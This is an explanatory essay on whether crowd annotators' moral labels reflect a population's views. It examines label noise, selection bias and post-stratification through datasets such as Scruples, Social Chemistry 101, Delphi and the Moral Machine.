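# Do Annotators' Moral Labels Represent a Society's Moral Views?

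## What a split among annotators could be evidence of

Annotators label data, such as sentences, photographs or a chatbot's answers, so that developers can train or test a computer system on it. They usually work for pay on an online platform. Some annotation tasks have a clear right answer, such as marking whether a photograph contains a bicycle. Moral annotation is less settled. An annotator reads a short account of what somebody did and marks the action right or wrong, or picks the better of two answers from a language model (a system that generates text). Developers often collect several labels for each item, and on moral items the labels often conflict.

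Suppose ten annotators judge a mother who goes through her teenage son's private messages because she suspects he is taking drugs. Seven answer "wrong" and three answer "not wrong". Machine-learning researchers have long taken the majority vote, so the item enters the dataset as "wrong" and the other three answers are lost. The alternative is to keep the label distribution, the share of annotators who gave each answer, here 70% and 30%. Researchers call this distribution a soft label when they train a model on it, and they call the single majority answer a hard label. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues for soft labels on the technical grounds that a neural network already produces a probability for each possible answer, and that training on hard labels pushes it towards false confidence on items that divide people.

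It is less clear what the 70% is a fact about. Getting from ten recorded clicks to a conclusion about morality takes three inferences:

- from the recorded answers to what those ten annotators think;
- from what they think to the views of a target population, meaning the people whose views the developer wants to describe, such as the adults of one country;
- from the population's views to what is right.

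Each of these can fail while the other two hold.

### From the recorded answers to the annotators' views

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) argues that annotation is an act of measurement and that researchers should judge it as one. Measurement in this sense means defining a concept, building an instrument for it, applying the instrument, and then checking the results for reliability (would the procedure give the same result again?) and validity (does the result capture the concept?). In the example, the concept is each annotator's view of the mother's conduct, and the instrument is one sentence with two buttons. Harvey and colleagues object to the habit of treating agreement as proof of quality, since annotators can all misread the task in the same way. Likewise, a split does not by itself show that the annotators hold different views.

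They trace annotation problems to five sources: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the annotator's identity. Several of these could produce a seven-to-three split. One annotator may have clicked the wrong button. Another may have pictured a thirteen-year-old son while the rest pictured a nineteen-year-old, so that they judged different acts. An annotator who wanted to know how strong the suspicion was may have guessed because the form had no option for "it depends".

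Annotators may also leave their own opinions out of their labels. Workers tend to see the requester, the client who posts the task, as better informed than they are. *Whose Ground Truth?* (Denton, Díaz and colleagues, 2021) describes how they then try to judge from the requester's standpoint when something is unclear. Sometimes the requester wants this. A dataset meant to capture a platform's content policy needs labels that follow the policy, whatever the annotator thinks of it.

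An annotator may answer sincerely and still answer differently another day. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants, 30 in one study and 82 in another, completed up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six scenarios appeared in every session, with the patients and their features in a different order. In the larger study, participants kept to their usual choice about 99% of the time on scenarios where nearly everyone agreed. On the controversial scenarios, participants across the two studies departed from their usual choice around 10–18% of the time. The unstable answers were therefore concentrated on the items that divide people, which are also the items where a distribution of labels is most useful. Accidental clicks probably explain little of this inconsistency,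 because the larger study made participants confirm each choice in a pop-up window and they went back to change it in fewer than 2% of trials. Boerstler and colleagues measured each person's consistency but did not test whether the overall shares changed, and individual changes in opposite directions could cancel out.

*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works on annotator disagreement, cites a higher figure for language tasks in general. In a 2025 study by Abercrombie and colleagues, annotators responded inconsistently around 25% of the time across four tasks. The survey also lists the task itself as a cause of disagreement, since instructions, answer scales and the order of items all shift the labels (a framing effect).

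*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) applies a statistical model of labelling to this problem. In its case study, disagreement came mostly from stable tendencies of individual annotators and consistent patterns between particular pairs of them, more than from ambiguity in the items. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that splits are mostly noise. But a developer with only one answer per person cannot tell firm disagreement from wavering without asking the same people again. Seven people who firmly say "wrong" and three who firmly say "not wrong" can produce the same record as ten waverers who each say "wrong" seven times in ten.

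### From the annotators' views to the population's

Grant that all ten answered as they believe and would do so again. Ten is still a very small number. Suppose the annotators are a random draw from a larger group in which a share *p* would answer "wrong". The standard error of the observed share, roughly its typical distance from *p*, is then

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

where *n* is the number of labels. For *p* = 0.7 and *n* = 10 this is √(0.21/10), or about 0.14. The customary margin of two standard errors on either side stretches from roughly 40% to nearly 100%, which rules out very little. An evenly divided group would give seven or more "wrong" answers out of ten about 17% of the time by luck alone. With 1,000 labels the standard error falls to about 0.014 and the margin narrows to between 67% and 73%.

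That is sampling error, and collecting more labels reduces it. Selection bias arises when the people who take part differ from those who do not, and more labels from the same source do not reduce it. Suppose 80% of group A and 30% of group B call the mother's conduct "wrong". The annotator pool, meaning everyone who labelled the dataset, is 80% group A and 20% group B, while the target population is split evenly between them.

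| | Group A | Group B | Share answering "wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator pool | 80% | 20% | 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30% = 70% |
| Target population | 50% | 50% | 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 30% = 55% |

A developer with 1,000 labels from this pool would get about 70%, with a margin of three points either way, and the population's figure of 55% would lie far outside that margin. The typical total error is the square root of the sum of the squares of the pool's bias and the sampling error. With ten labels it is √(0.15² + 0.145²), or about 0.21. With 1,000 it is about 0.15, and more labels from the same pool would not bring it below that. The 70% correctly describes the pool, and nobody in the example misread the item or answered carelessly. A developer who knew each annotator's group could recover the 55% by post-stratification, which weights each group to its share of the population, provided that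 the group B members in the pool answer as group B at large would.

Real annotator pools do lean in ways like this. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) concludes that collected labels are a poor proxy for the views of the people with a stake in a system. It notes that US workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, are disproportionately white and young compared with the US population. Platforms also often set no limit on how much one person may label, so a dataset can hold mainly the opinions of its most prolific annotators, and collecting more labels from the same people does not correct for their leanings.

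A skewed pool is also a bigger problem when each item has few labels. The simulations in *NUTMEG* (2025), a method for separating careless labels from real differences between groups, varied the minority's share of the pool from 10% to 50% and the number of annotators per item from 3 to 15. The smaller the minority, the more labels the method needed to estimate its opinion, and at the low end some items had no minority annotators. In the pool from the table, an item with three randomly assigned labels has a 51% chance (0.8³) of having none from group B. With ten labels, the chance is still about 11%, and a seven-to-three split on such an item would be a split within group A.

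### From the population's views to what is right

If every adult in the country answered a flawless survey honestly and consistently, and 55% said "wrong", we would know what the country thinks of the mother. The result would bear on whether she actually did wrong only with a further premise, such as that ordinary moral judgments tend to be correct, or that a majority has the authority to decide such things. People can agree on every number in the survey and still disagree about that premise. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a review of attempts to preserve the variety of human preferences in these systems, makes the same distinction for developers, between learning what people believe and deciding how a system should act on those beliefs.

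The word "pluralism" can blur that distinction because it has two senses. One is descriptive moral diversity, the fact that people hold different moral views. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* finds little controversy that moral disagreement is widespread within and between societies, and gives the death penalty and euthanasia as examples. Annotators aren't needed to establish this, but the distribution of their labels might show how large the disagreement is, on which items, and among whom. Descriptive moral relativism is a stronger empirical thesis. The encyclopedia's *Moral Relativism* states it as the claim that moral disagreements across societies are deep, widespread and much more significant than any agreements. A seven-to-three split on one item is far too little evidence for that claim.

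The other sense is value pluralism, a philosophical thesis about values themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Value Pluralism*, pluralists hold that there are several different values, which can't be reduced to each other or to a "supervalue", while monists hold that there is ultimately only one. Neither position predicts how ten annotators will divide. Ten monists who believe that only well-being matters could split seven to three over the mother because they disagree about whether reading the messages would protect her son or drive him away. Ten pluralists who regard privacy and safety as separate values could all answer "wrong" because they all give privacy more weight in this case. A label distribution can therefore show moral diversity at most, not whether value pluralism is true.

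Philosophers face a similar problem when they compare whole societies. Wong (1998) points out in *Descriptive relativism* that differences in moral belief may come from people applying the same values under different conditions. He also gives the relativist's reply that this cannot explain every dispute, since disagreement over eating animals, the moral status of the foetus, or sacrificing one innocent person for a hundred seems to go deeper. Even if that reply is right, it shows that people hold different fundamental values, not that those values are correct. Weinstock (1998) argues in *Moral pluralism* that pluralism, unlike relativism, places rational constraints on what can count as a moral value. A label distribution has no such constraints, so an answer given out of spite counts as much as any other.

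### The case for keeping the distribution

These difficulties don't favor the majority label, which has all of them and also discards information. A developer who records that seven annotators chose "wrong" and three did not can still work out the majority later, but the split can't be recovered from the label "wrong" alone. In *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022), Barbara Plank proposed the term "human label variation" for disagreement that comes from genuine dispute, subjectivity, or more than one plausible answer. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, describe a field that first discarded disagreement as noise and then began to use it as a signal to improve its models. They argue that the field should now preserve disagreement as a *Selbstzweck*, German for an end in itself, because disagreement embodies human pluralism.

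Xu and colleagues report that over 30% of the examples in two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, contain disagreement, and that fewer than 25% of those cases are pure annotation error. In these datasets, annotators choose between two answers from a language model. Developers use the choices to train a reward model, a program whose scores for answers guide the language model's further training. Xu and colleagues' source, *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), found diverging preferences in about 39% of MultiPref but only 24% of HelpSteer2. Its "errors" category accounts for 14% of the disputed cases in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, but this category covers faults in the *model's* answers, which annotators may miss or weigh differently, rather than annotators' own mistakes.

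The other causes matter more for moral labels, and most of them are not moral. A case could have several causes at once. The length of the answer played a part in 38% of disputed cases in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, formatting in 20% and 32%, and a vague prompt in 20% and 22%. Refusals on safety grounds, which are closer to ethics, played a part in 16% of the MultiPref cases and none of the HelpSteer2 cases. The evidence therefore supports the claim that most disagreement in these datasets is not error. It gives much less support to Xu and colleagues' further step of reading the variation as a record of plural human values, because a good deal of the variation is disagreement about things like formatting.

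Their practical argument is better supported. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favoured one answer about as strongly when annotators had disagreed as when they had agreed, even after training on every individual label. Reward models that predicted a distribution of scores were better at distinguishing the two cases. Keeping every label is therefore not enough, because the training method also has to make use of them. Xu and colleagues compare building a preference dataset to running a survey, and advise developers to define the target population, recruit with quotas and release each annotator's labels. When a single decision is needed, they point to the example of courts, which issue one binding ruling by majority vote and record the dissenting opinions.

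*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) turns the idea of keeping distributions into a target for the finished model. It calls a model distributionally pluralistic with respect to a population *G* if, for any prompt, the model is as likely to give each response as *G* is. In the two-group example, such a model would answer "wrong" 55% of the time. A model that had learned the pool's soft label perfectly would answer "wrong" 70% of the time, so it would be distributionally pluralistic with respect to the pool but 15 percentage points off for the population. Despite its name, the property concerns descriptive moral diversity. It requires a match with how often people give each answer and implies nothing about how many basic values there are.

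Sorensen and colleagues see a use for such models in simulating populations and piloting surveys, where the goal is to reproduce public opinion faithfully. They are more guarded about general assistants, noting that it is unclear whose answers a product like ChatGPT should match and that for many open-ended questions no data on response frequencies may exist. A model that matches frequencies will also give common answers often, even when those answers are harmful. They suggest developers might limit this by first setting a range of reasonable responses. Setting that range requires a judgment that cannot be derived from the frequencies. Sorensen and colleagues also offer a moral reason for pluralism in general, which is that many modern societies value the acceptance of competing values in itself. A developer would have to defend that normative premise separately from any count of labels.

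A model can also match the whole population while making large errors about its parts, as Wu and Bodhwani show with a hypothetical example. The same could happen with groups A and B. If a model answered "wrong" 30% of the time when speaking for group A and 80% when speaking for group B, it would have the two groups exactly reversed, but its overall figure would still be 55%.

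## Labels from Reddit and Mechanical Turk in Scruples, Social Chemistry 101 and Delphi

Between 2020 and 2022, researchers released several large collections of moral judgments for training language models. Most of the judgments came from the internet forum Reddit and from Mechanical Turk. Both supply convenience samples, made up of whoever was easy to reach or chose to take part. The collections date from an earlier generation of language models, but their makers documented them well enough to show where the labels came from and, in a few cases, whose views they resembled.

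### Votes on a Reddit forum

Members of the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?" describe a conflict from their own lives and ask whether they were in the wrong. Others comment and vote that the poster is wrong, the other person is wrong, everybody is, nobody is, or the story needs more information. *Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2021) contains 32,766 of these anecdotes, with about 625,000 votes, from six months in 2018 and 2019. In one, the poster had told a door-to-door salesman "Sorry, not interested" and shut the door before he could speak, and all seven voters said the salesman was wrong.

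Lourie and colleagues kept the label distribution for every anecdote, and they interpret each label's share of the votes as the probability that a member of the community holds that opinion. But the median anecdote has only eight votes, so an observed share of 70% has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. The voters also chose which stories to answer, so each anecdote has its own self-selected group of judges. If people comment mainly on stories that annoy them, the votes reflect the opinions of annoyed readers rather than those of the forum's members as a whole.

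They also changed what their models predict. A standard classifier ends in a softmax layer, which turns the network's raw scores into one probability per verdict. As Lourie and colleagues point out, a prediction of 50% is then ambiguous. The model may be sure that opinion is evenly divided, or it may expect everyone to agree without knowing on which side. In their alternative, the network outputs a positive number α for each verdict. Together these numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible split of the vote. The expected share for a verdict is its α divided by *A*, the total of all the αs, and the standard deviation around an expected share *m* is

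√(*m*(1 − *m*) / (*A* + 1))

Suppose a model predicts that, on average, 70% of voters will blame the author. If *A* is 100, the standard deviation is about 5 percentage points, so the predicted split is close to seventy-thirty. If *A* is 1, the standard deviation is about 32 points, and the model predicts a nearly unanimous vote, probably against the author but possibly in the author's favor.

Training on the split of votes instead of the majority label helped a little. The language model RoBERTa's average prediction error (cross-entropy, where lower is better) fell from 1.043 with majority labels to 1.027 with the Dirichlet method, and ordinary soft labels did just as well. Lourie and colleagues estimated that even a predictor that knew the exact share of the community behind each verdict would have an error of about 0.735, because people disagree and nobody can foresee which of them will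 vote.

All of this uncertainty is about how the forum would vote, not how any country would. Lourie and colleagues warn that one community's norms may be inappropriate for another.

A companion dataset, the Dilemmas, pairs short descriptions of actions taken from the anecdotes, such as asking a family to keep a toddler quiet in a library and putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. For each of 10,000 pairs, five Mechanical Turk workers chose the less ethical action. Lourie and colleagues had first screened the workers with a program that scores each worker's reliability by their agreement with the others. Such a screen removes careless workers, but it can also remove careful ones with unusual moral views, which narrows the range of opinion in the labels.

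### Rules of thumb from 137 workers

In *Social Chemistry 101*, Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) had crowd workers write moral rules as well as label them. The workers read about 104,000 one-sentence situations, roughly 60% of them titles of Reddit posts and the rest from an advice column and a collection of short stories. For each situation they wrote one to five rules of thumb, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am", 292,000 in all. Workers then broke each rule down into an action and a set of attributes, including how good or bad the action is, how much cultural pressure surrounds it, and how many people would agree with the judgment.

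Social Chemistry 101 instructed workers to record the good-or-bad judgment expressed in each rule, not their own. A worker who saw no harm in making a smoothie early in the morning still had to record a rule's disapproval of it. Workers recorded any disagreement separately, by estimating what portion of people would probably agree with the rule, from under 1% to over 90%. The label "controversial" therefore means that a worker guessed people would split about evenly. Most rules also have no label distribution, because the dataset has only 365,000 breakdowns for its 292,000 rules.

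The 137 workers had passed a paid test and a trial period. Of these, 89% identified as white and 7% (about ten people) as Black. Among all the workers, 55% were women, 39% were in their thirties, 44% had a bachelor's degree, and 94% had spent at least ten years in the United States. Forbes and colleagues describe their subject as the norms of English-speaking cultures in North America.

To test whether workers' traits affected the labels, Social Chemistry 101 had 50 workers annotate each of 400 rules and regressed the labels on those traits. The clearest effects were on workers' estimates of how many people would agree with a judgment. These estimates were higher among women, city residents, workers with more education, workers from larger households and workers in states that vote Democratic. Labels for cultural pressure varied only with the state's politics, and only slightly. The paper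 is inconsistent about the good-or-bad judgment. Its table of results shows an effect only for education, but its text also reports that women and younger workers chose more favourable labels.

Weak effects on the good-or-bad judgment are poor evidence that workers of different backgrounds share moral views. The rule already contained the judgment workers were asked to record, so their answers could reveal little about their own views. The regression also used the voting record of a worker's state in place of the worker's own politics. The table has no row for race, and the pool's ten or so Black workers would hardly have been enough to estimate its effect.

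### What the platforms' users are like

Ziems, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *The Moral Integrity Corpus*, recorded their workers' politics, which they note was missing from Scruples, Social Chemistry 101 and other popular moral datasets. They took questions from Reddit, collected chatbots' answers, and had three workers write a rule of thumb about each answer. The 186 Mechanical Turk workers were all in the United States. Ziems and colleagues call this pool primarily liberal; 25% of the workers leaned conservative, and they wrote 22% of the annotations.

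The workers also completed a short version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures how much weight a person gives to care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. As earlier research had predicted, liberal workers put more weight on care and fairness than on the other three, while conservative workers weighted the five more evenly. The pool's politics are therefore likely to matter when, for example, fairness to a stranger conflicts with loyalty to a friend.

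Ziems and colleagues cite earlier surveys which found that Mechanical Turk workers tend to be less religious, more educated and more often unemployed than the general population. The most common type of US worker on the platform was a fairly young married man with at least one child. Reddit users tend to be young and middle-aged men.

However, these profiles are a poor guide to who labeled any particular dataset. Most of the workers on Social Chemistry 101 were women, 53% were single and 63% had no children. Who works on a task depends on who notices it, wants it and passes its entry test, so a developer needs records of the people who did the work.

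### Delphi and its merged training data

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) introduced Delphi, the best-known moral model of the period. A user typed a short description of an action, and Delphi returned a verdict. The output was "It's wrong" for killing a bear and "It's okay" for killing a bear to save your child.

Jiang and colleagues trained Delphi on the Commonsense Norm Bank, which merges five existing datasets. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) traced the origins of all five in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*. Scruples, Social Chemistry 101 and a third dataset, Moral Stories, take all or much of their material from "Am I the Asshole?", and Moral Stories extends Social Chemistry 101. The other two also contain some text from Reddit. All the judgments come from Mechanical Turk workers, since Delphi used only the Dilemmas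 part of Scruples and not the forum's votes. Where the datasets give demographics, the workers are overwhelmingly white and American. Merging the datasets therefore did little to widen the range of people who supplied the text and judgments.

Jiang and colleagues went back to Mechanical Turk to check the answers that came out of the model. According to Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, an earlier version of the same critique, three workers assessed whether each answer was plausible, and the majority vote became the final label. Suppose a share *p* of the worker pool would accept an answer. The chance that at least two of three randomly chosen workers accept it is

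3*p*² − 2*p*³

For *p* = 0.7 this is about 78%. An answer that three workers in ten would reject therefore usually passes, and the final label does not record the objection. The question workers are asked also hides disagreement, because someone can find both "It's wrong" and "It's okay" plausible things to say about abortion, whatever their own view.

### Whose judgments the labels matched

Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *NLPositionality*, measured how closely different groups of people agreed with these labels. Three of the five authors had also worked on Delphi. The team took 300 actions from Social Chemistry 101 that workers had marked as controversial and posted them on LabintheWild, a website where volunteers take part in experiments to learn about themselves. There, 612 people gave 11,294 ratings on a five-point scale from "very bad" to "very good".

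Santy and colleagues averaged each demographic group's ratings of each action, then calculated the correlation between these averages and the original labels. A correlation of 1 means that a group's ratings rise and fall exactly in step with the labels, and 0 means that the two have no linear relationship. The correlation was 0.76 for people who had lived longest in English-speaking countries, 0.74 for people with a college education, 0.73 for white participants, and 0.62 for people whose native language was not English.

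Delphi's verdicts followed a similar but weaker pattern, with correlations of 0.61 for English-speaking countries, 0.66 for the college-educated and 0.61 for white participants. Its highest regional correlation was 0.72, for the Baltic countries, but that figure is based on only 140 ratings. GPT-4, a general-purpose language model, reached 0.74 for English-speaking countries. Santy and colleagues conclude that the datasets and models align mostly with Western, white, college-educated and younger people, and that datasets tend to align with their own annotators.

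Part of the pattern may come from the size of the groups. An average of ten ratings is less noisy than a single rating, and noise lowers a correlation. White participants supplied about ten ratings per action, while Black participants supplied between one and two. (The site asked only people in the United States about ethnicity.) If one rating has a reliability of *r*, an average of *k* ratings has a reliability of

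*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

and the observed correlation is the true one multiplied by the square root of that reliability. Santy and colleagues report a standard measure of agreement within each group, which was 0.55 for white participants and 0.52 for Black participants, so 0.5 is a reasonable rough value for *r*. The last column of the table gives the correlation to expect if the smaller group agreed with the labels exactly as well as the larger group and differed only in its number of ratings.

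| Larger and smaller group | Ratings per action | Observed correlations | Expected for the smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and Black participants | 10.3 and 1.6 | 0.73 and 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Aged 20–30 and aged 30–40 | 13.6 and 2.9 | 0.74 and 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Native and non-native English speakers | 24.5 and 7.2 | 0.76 and 0.62 | 0.73 |
| English-speaking and "Confucian" countries | 27.6 and 1.8 | 0.76 and 0.75 | 0.62 |

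The gaps by race and age are about what group size alone would produce, so these correlations are weak evidence of real differences, though such differences may exist. The language gap is larger than group size would explain. Non-native speakers agreed less among themselves, at 0.40, but allowing for this lowers their expected correlation only to about 0.70, well above the observed 0.62, so the labels do seem to fit native English speakers better. The last row is evidence against simply calling the labels Western, because people from the East Asian countries that the World Values Survey classes as Confucian matched the labels much better than expected from their small number of ratings.

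A correlation also doesn't measure differences in severity, since a group could rate every action one point lower than the labels and still have a correlation of 1. Women's average rating for "telling a woman what to do" was −1.33 on a scale from −2 to 2, and men's was −0.38. The volunteers and the original workers also answered different questions. The volunteers gave their own ethical view, whereas the workers transcribed the judgment in a rule.

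The volunteers were self-selected. Santy and colleagues acknowledge that their sample does not represent the world's population, since taking part required internet access, and that selection bias probably affected who took part. The project's two tasks, on morality and hate speech, drew volunteers from 87 countries, but 73% of the moral ratings came from people who had lived longest in English-speaking countries, and about two-thirds came from people between 10 and 30 years old. The site advertised the experiment with the question "Could you live with an AI and its morals?", which would attract people interested in AI. After each rating, it displayed the answers of an AI system and of other participants from the same country, which may have influenced later ratings. The study therefore compares one convenience sample with another. It shows that the labels fit some volunteers better than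 others, but how well they fit the adults of any one country remains unknown.

### Talat and colleagues' objections, and the replies

Jiang and colleagues described the judgments behind Delphi as diverse. In the 2021 version of their paper, Talat and colleagues count sixteen uses of the word in the Delphi paper and ask what it refers to. It could mean that the workers held different moral views, that they came from different backgrounds, or just that the items covered many topics. Talat and colleagues found no demographic information about the Delphi team's workers and no indication that anyone had asked them about their moral attitudes. Jiang and colleagues write that the judgments were collected "regardless of age, gender, or sociocultural background", but recruiting without regard to these traits produces whatever mix of workers the platform supplies.

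This objection shows that the claim of diversity lacked evidence, not that the workers all thought alike. Talat and colleagues themselves call demographic traits an imperfect proxy for moral views at best. A mostly white American pool could disagree widely about ethics. A demographically balanced pool could also miss important moral positions, which other researchers have since tested. Ziems and colleagues examined workers' views more directly by asking about their politics and moral concerns.

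Some of the variety in the data wasn't about morality. Delphi's output was "It's bad" for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, and "you shouldn't" for drinking coffee, whether the drinker was a Mormon or a pregnant woman. Talat and colleagues object that Delphi's "descriptive morality" treats medical advice, religious rules and ethics as one category.

The published 2022 version focuses on how Delphi uses the judgments. Jiang and colleagues had called Delphi a model of descriptive ethics, the study of what people believe about right and wrong. Talat and colleagues answer that a system that responds "It's wrong" to a new case is prescribing, whatever its makers intended. They add that a description of people's views should be expected to include conflicting judgments, but a set of norms that includes them contradicts itself.

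The strength of this objection depends on the form of the output. "Seventy percent of these workers would call this wrong" is a prediction that anyone could test by asking the workers, whereas "It's wrong" leaves out whose judgment it is and how many people shared it. The objection is therefore strong against Delphi's verdicts but much weaker against predictions of moral opinion. It mostly doesn't apply to Scruples, whose models predict how a community's votes will divide. Talat and colleagues allow that a representative corpus of this kind might be useful for descriptive ethics if researchers justify it by comparison with established methods such as surveys and ethnography.

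They also argue that averaging people's moral judgments does not produce an ethics. A crowd's average guess of an ox's weight can be checked against the actual weight, but they see no equivalent check for morality. Their example is prejudice against Roma people, which is common in much of Europe and is the majority view in some areas. A model trained on judgments collected there could learn it. Delphi has a problem even as a measure of public opinion, because its verdicts rest on the leading opinion in a pool of crowd workers. Talat and colleagues also raise a concern about accountability, since the workers could have defended or withdrawn their own judgments but had no control over the new verdicts that Delphi derived from them.

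Jiang and colleagues had conceded some of this from the start. Their 2021 paper limits its judgments mainly to the English-speaking cultures of the United States in the 21st century, and the public demonstration of Delphi came with a warning against using its outputs as advice. Ziems and colleagues, who cite the critique, respond by treating each rule of thumb as one view among several. Each rule comes with its writer's estimate of how many people worldwide would agree. These estimates are unreliable, since human annotators' answers correlated at only 0.17 with the recorded estimates. Ziems and colleagues also plan to use the corpus to penalise immoral chatbot answers during training, which requires someone to decide which rules to enforce.

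The Delphi team replied most fully in the journal version of their paper, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. The paper describes Delphi as trained to predict the moral judgments of US participants, and it lists limited cultural awareness and susceptibility to bias among the system's failings. It bases the method on the philosopher John Rawls's proposal to start from people's judgments about particular cases, and it explores combining such judgments with principles imposed from above.

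Describing the model more narrowly, as a model of US participants, resolves much of the complaint about diversity, because it then doesn't have to represent anyone else's views. But a pool of Mechanical Turk workers is still not the American public. The appeal to Rawls has a separate problem, because he wanted to start from the considered judgments of competent people, made under conditions that favour good judgment, and a paid worker who labels items in quick succession may not be in those conditions.

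## The Moral Machine and its self-selected respondents

Scruples and Social Chemistry 101 each contain fewer than a million judgments. The Moral Machine, a website that researchers designed as a "serious game", collected about 40 million. Its users also chose to take part, so it is another convenience sample and a good test of how far size can make up for self-selection.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, analysed 39.61 million decisions that people in 233 countries and territories made between June 2016 and December 2017. They reported over 2.3 million participants. Each decision concerns a driverless car whose brakes have suddenly failed. The car will kill one group of characters if it stays on course and another if it swerves. In one dilemma, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, while swerving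 kills the car's three passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. Participants click on the outcome they prefer, with no option to say that it makes no difference.

The dilemmas vary nine attributes. Six concern the characters: whether they are humans or pets, how many there are, and their age, gender, physical fitness and social status. The other three are whether the pedestrians are crossing legally, whether the potential victims are pedestrians or passengers, and whether the car has to swerve to save them. A session consists of 13 dilemmas, two for each of the six character attributes and one that is entirely random. At the end, visitors see how their choices compare with other people's and can share the result on social media. Many later visitors presumably heard of the site this way.

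### Reading the average marginal component effect

Awad and colleagues summarise the decisions with the average marginal component effect, or AMCE. It comes from conjoint analysis, a survey method for working out how much each feature of a complicated option affects people's choices. Awad and colleagues turn each dilemma into two rows of data, one for each group of characters. A row lists the group's attributes and has a 1 if the visitor spared the group and a 0 if not. The AMCE for age is the share of younger groups that visitors spared minus the share of older groups that they spared:

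AMCE = P(spared | younger) − P(spared | older)

The site varied the other attributes at random, so younger and older groups were about equally likely to be crossing legally or to be in the path of the car. Those attributes therefore can't explain the difference between the two shares. Awad and colleagues reweighted the rows to correct for the site using some combinations more often than others.

The AMCE for age was 0.49, with a standard error of 0.0008. Every age dilemma set a younger group against an older one, and the visitor had to spare exactly one of them. A difference of 49 points therefore means visitors spared the younger group about 74.5% of the time and the older group about 25.5%. The AMCE for staying on course rather than swerving was only 0.06, a split of 53% to 47%. The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over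 the old.

An AMCE is an average over situations, and it can hide exceptions. Visitors strongly favoured humans over pets, but in the random dilemmas a criminal on their own did worse than a dog on its own. It is also an average over people, which matters more here because very different groups of visitors could produce the same 0.49:

- everyone spares the younger group about three times in four;
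- 74.5% of people always spare the younger group and the rest always spare the older one;
- 49% of people always spare the younger group, and the other 51% ignore age and decide on other grounds, so that they spare the younger group half the time.

In the last case, a narrow majority thinks age should not count. The AMCE can't distinguish this case from the others. A visitor who completes one session faces only two age dilemmas, too few to show which kind of person they are.

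The size of an AMCE also depends on which dilemmas the designers include. In the main analysis, men always faced women and the young always faced the old. The site later added some dilemmas with similar groups on both sides. Awad and colleagues left these out of their results and estimate that giving them equal weight would have halved the effects of age, gender, fitness, status and species. The ranking of the attributes therefore partly reflects how the designers built the dilemmas.

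### Who took part, and what reweighting changed

In October 2016 the site added an optional survey about age, gender, education, income, politics and religion. The analysis of individual differences covers the 492,921 people who completed it, roughly a fifth of all participants. About 70% of the respondents were men, and most were college-educated and in their twenties or thirties.

Awad and colleagues split these respondents by each of the six traits, comparing, for example, the most and least religious quarters, and calculated the nine AMCEs for each group. None of the splits reversed a preference. Men and women both preferred to spare women, although women did so more strongly. Changing the ratio of men to women among these respondents could change the size of this preference but could not produce an overall preference for sparing men, because a weighted average of two positive effects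 is positive.

They then checked the American results with post-stratification, using data on 15 million people from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. They divided respondents into 300 cells by age, gender, income and education. The Moral Machine had respondents in 280 of these cells, and the 20 empty ones held less than 4% of the census sample. After reweighting, the strongest effects hardly changed, and all nine effects kept their direction and order except for the small preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers.

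This is good evidence that the surplus of young men did not create the main American results. It is weaker evidence about Americans in general because, as Awad and colleagues acknowledge, participants may not resemble the other people in their demographic cell. A 25-year-old graduate who chooses to take part may differ from other 25-year-old graduates in ways the census does not record. The adjustment also left out politics and religion, which were not in the census data, and covered only the United States, one of the 130 countries in the cross-country analysis.

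Awad and colleagues also suggest treating the visitors as representative of a narrower population, internet users who are keen on technology and likely to be the first to buy driverless cars. That might suit a manufacturer's market research, but it works less well for a question about public morality, because the pedestrians a car might hit include many people who will never own one.

It is also unclear which population the worldwide averages should describe. The published averages weight each country by its share of the traffic. Weighting every country equally would make Luxembourg count as much as India, while weighting by population would let India and China dominate. Awad and colleagues consider each of these options defensible and open to criticism. A more careful sample would not settle the matter, since somebody has to choose the target population before a sample can represent it.

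Awad and colleagues' best evidence that the answers reflect more than the habits of internet users comes from comparing countries. They grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by their nine AMCEs, and the clusters broadly matched existing maps of cultural regions. Countries culturally closer to the United States, according to the World Values Survey, also tended to have Moral Machine results closer to those of the United States (correlation 0.49). Random clicking would not have produced these patterns. However, comparing countries can't reveal a bias they all share. If the site attracted unusually calculating people everywhere, every country's measured preference for saving more lives would be too high, but the differences between countries could still be roughly right.

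### Why size does not cure self-selection

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error of a sample average. Suppose *n* people out of a population of *N* take part. Then

sample average − population average = ρ × √((*N* − *n*)/*n*) × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the answers across the population, so it is larger when people disagree more. The middle term shrinks as the sample covers more of the population. The remaining term, ρ, is the correlation across the population between whether a person takes part (1 if they do, 0 if they don't) and the answer they would give. Meng calls it the data defect correlation. It is zero if people who would answer "yes" are as likely to take part as people who would answer "no".

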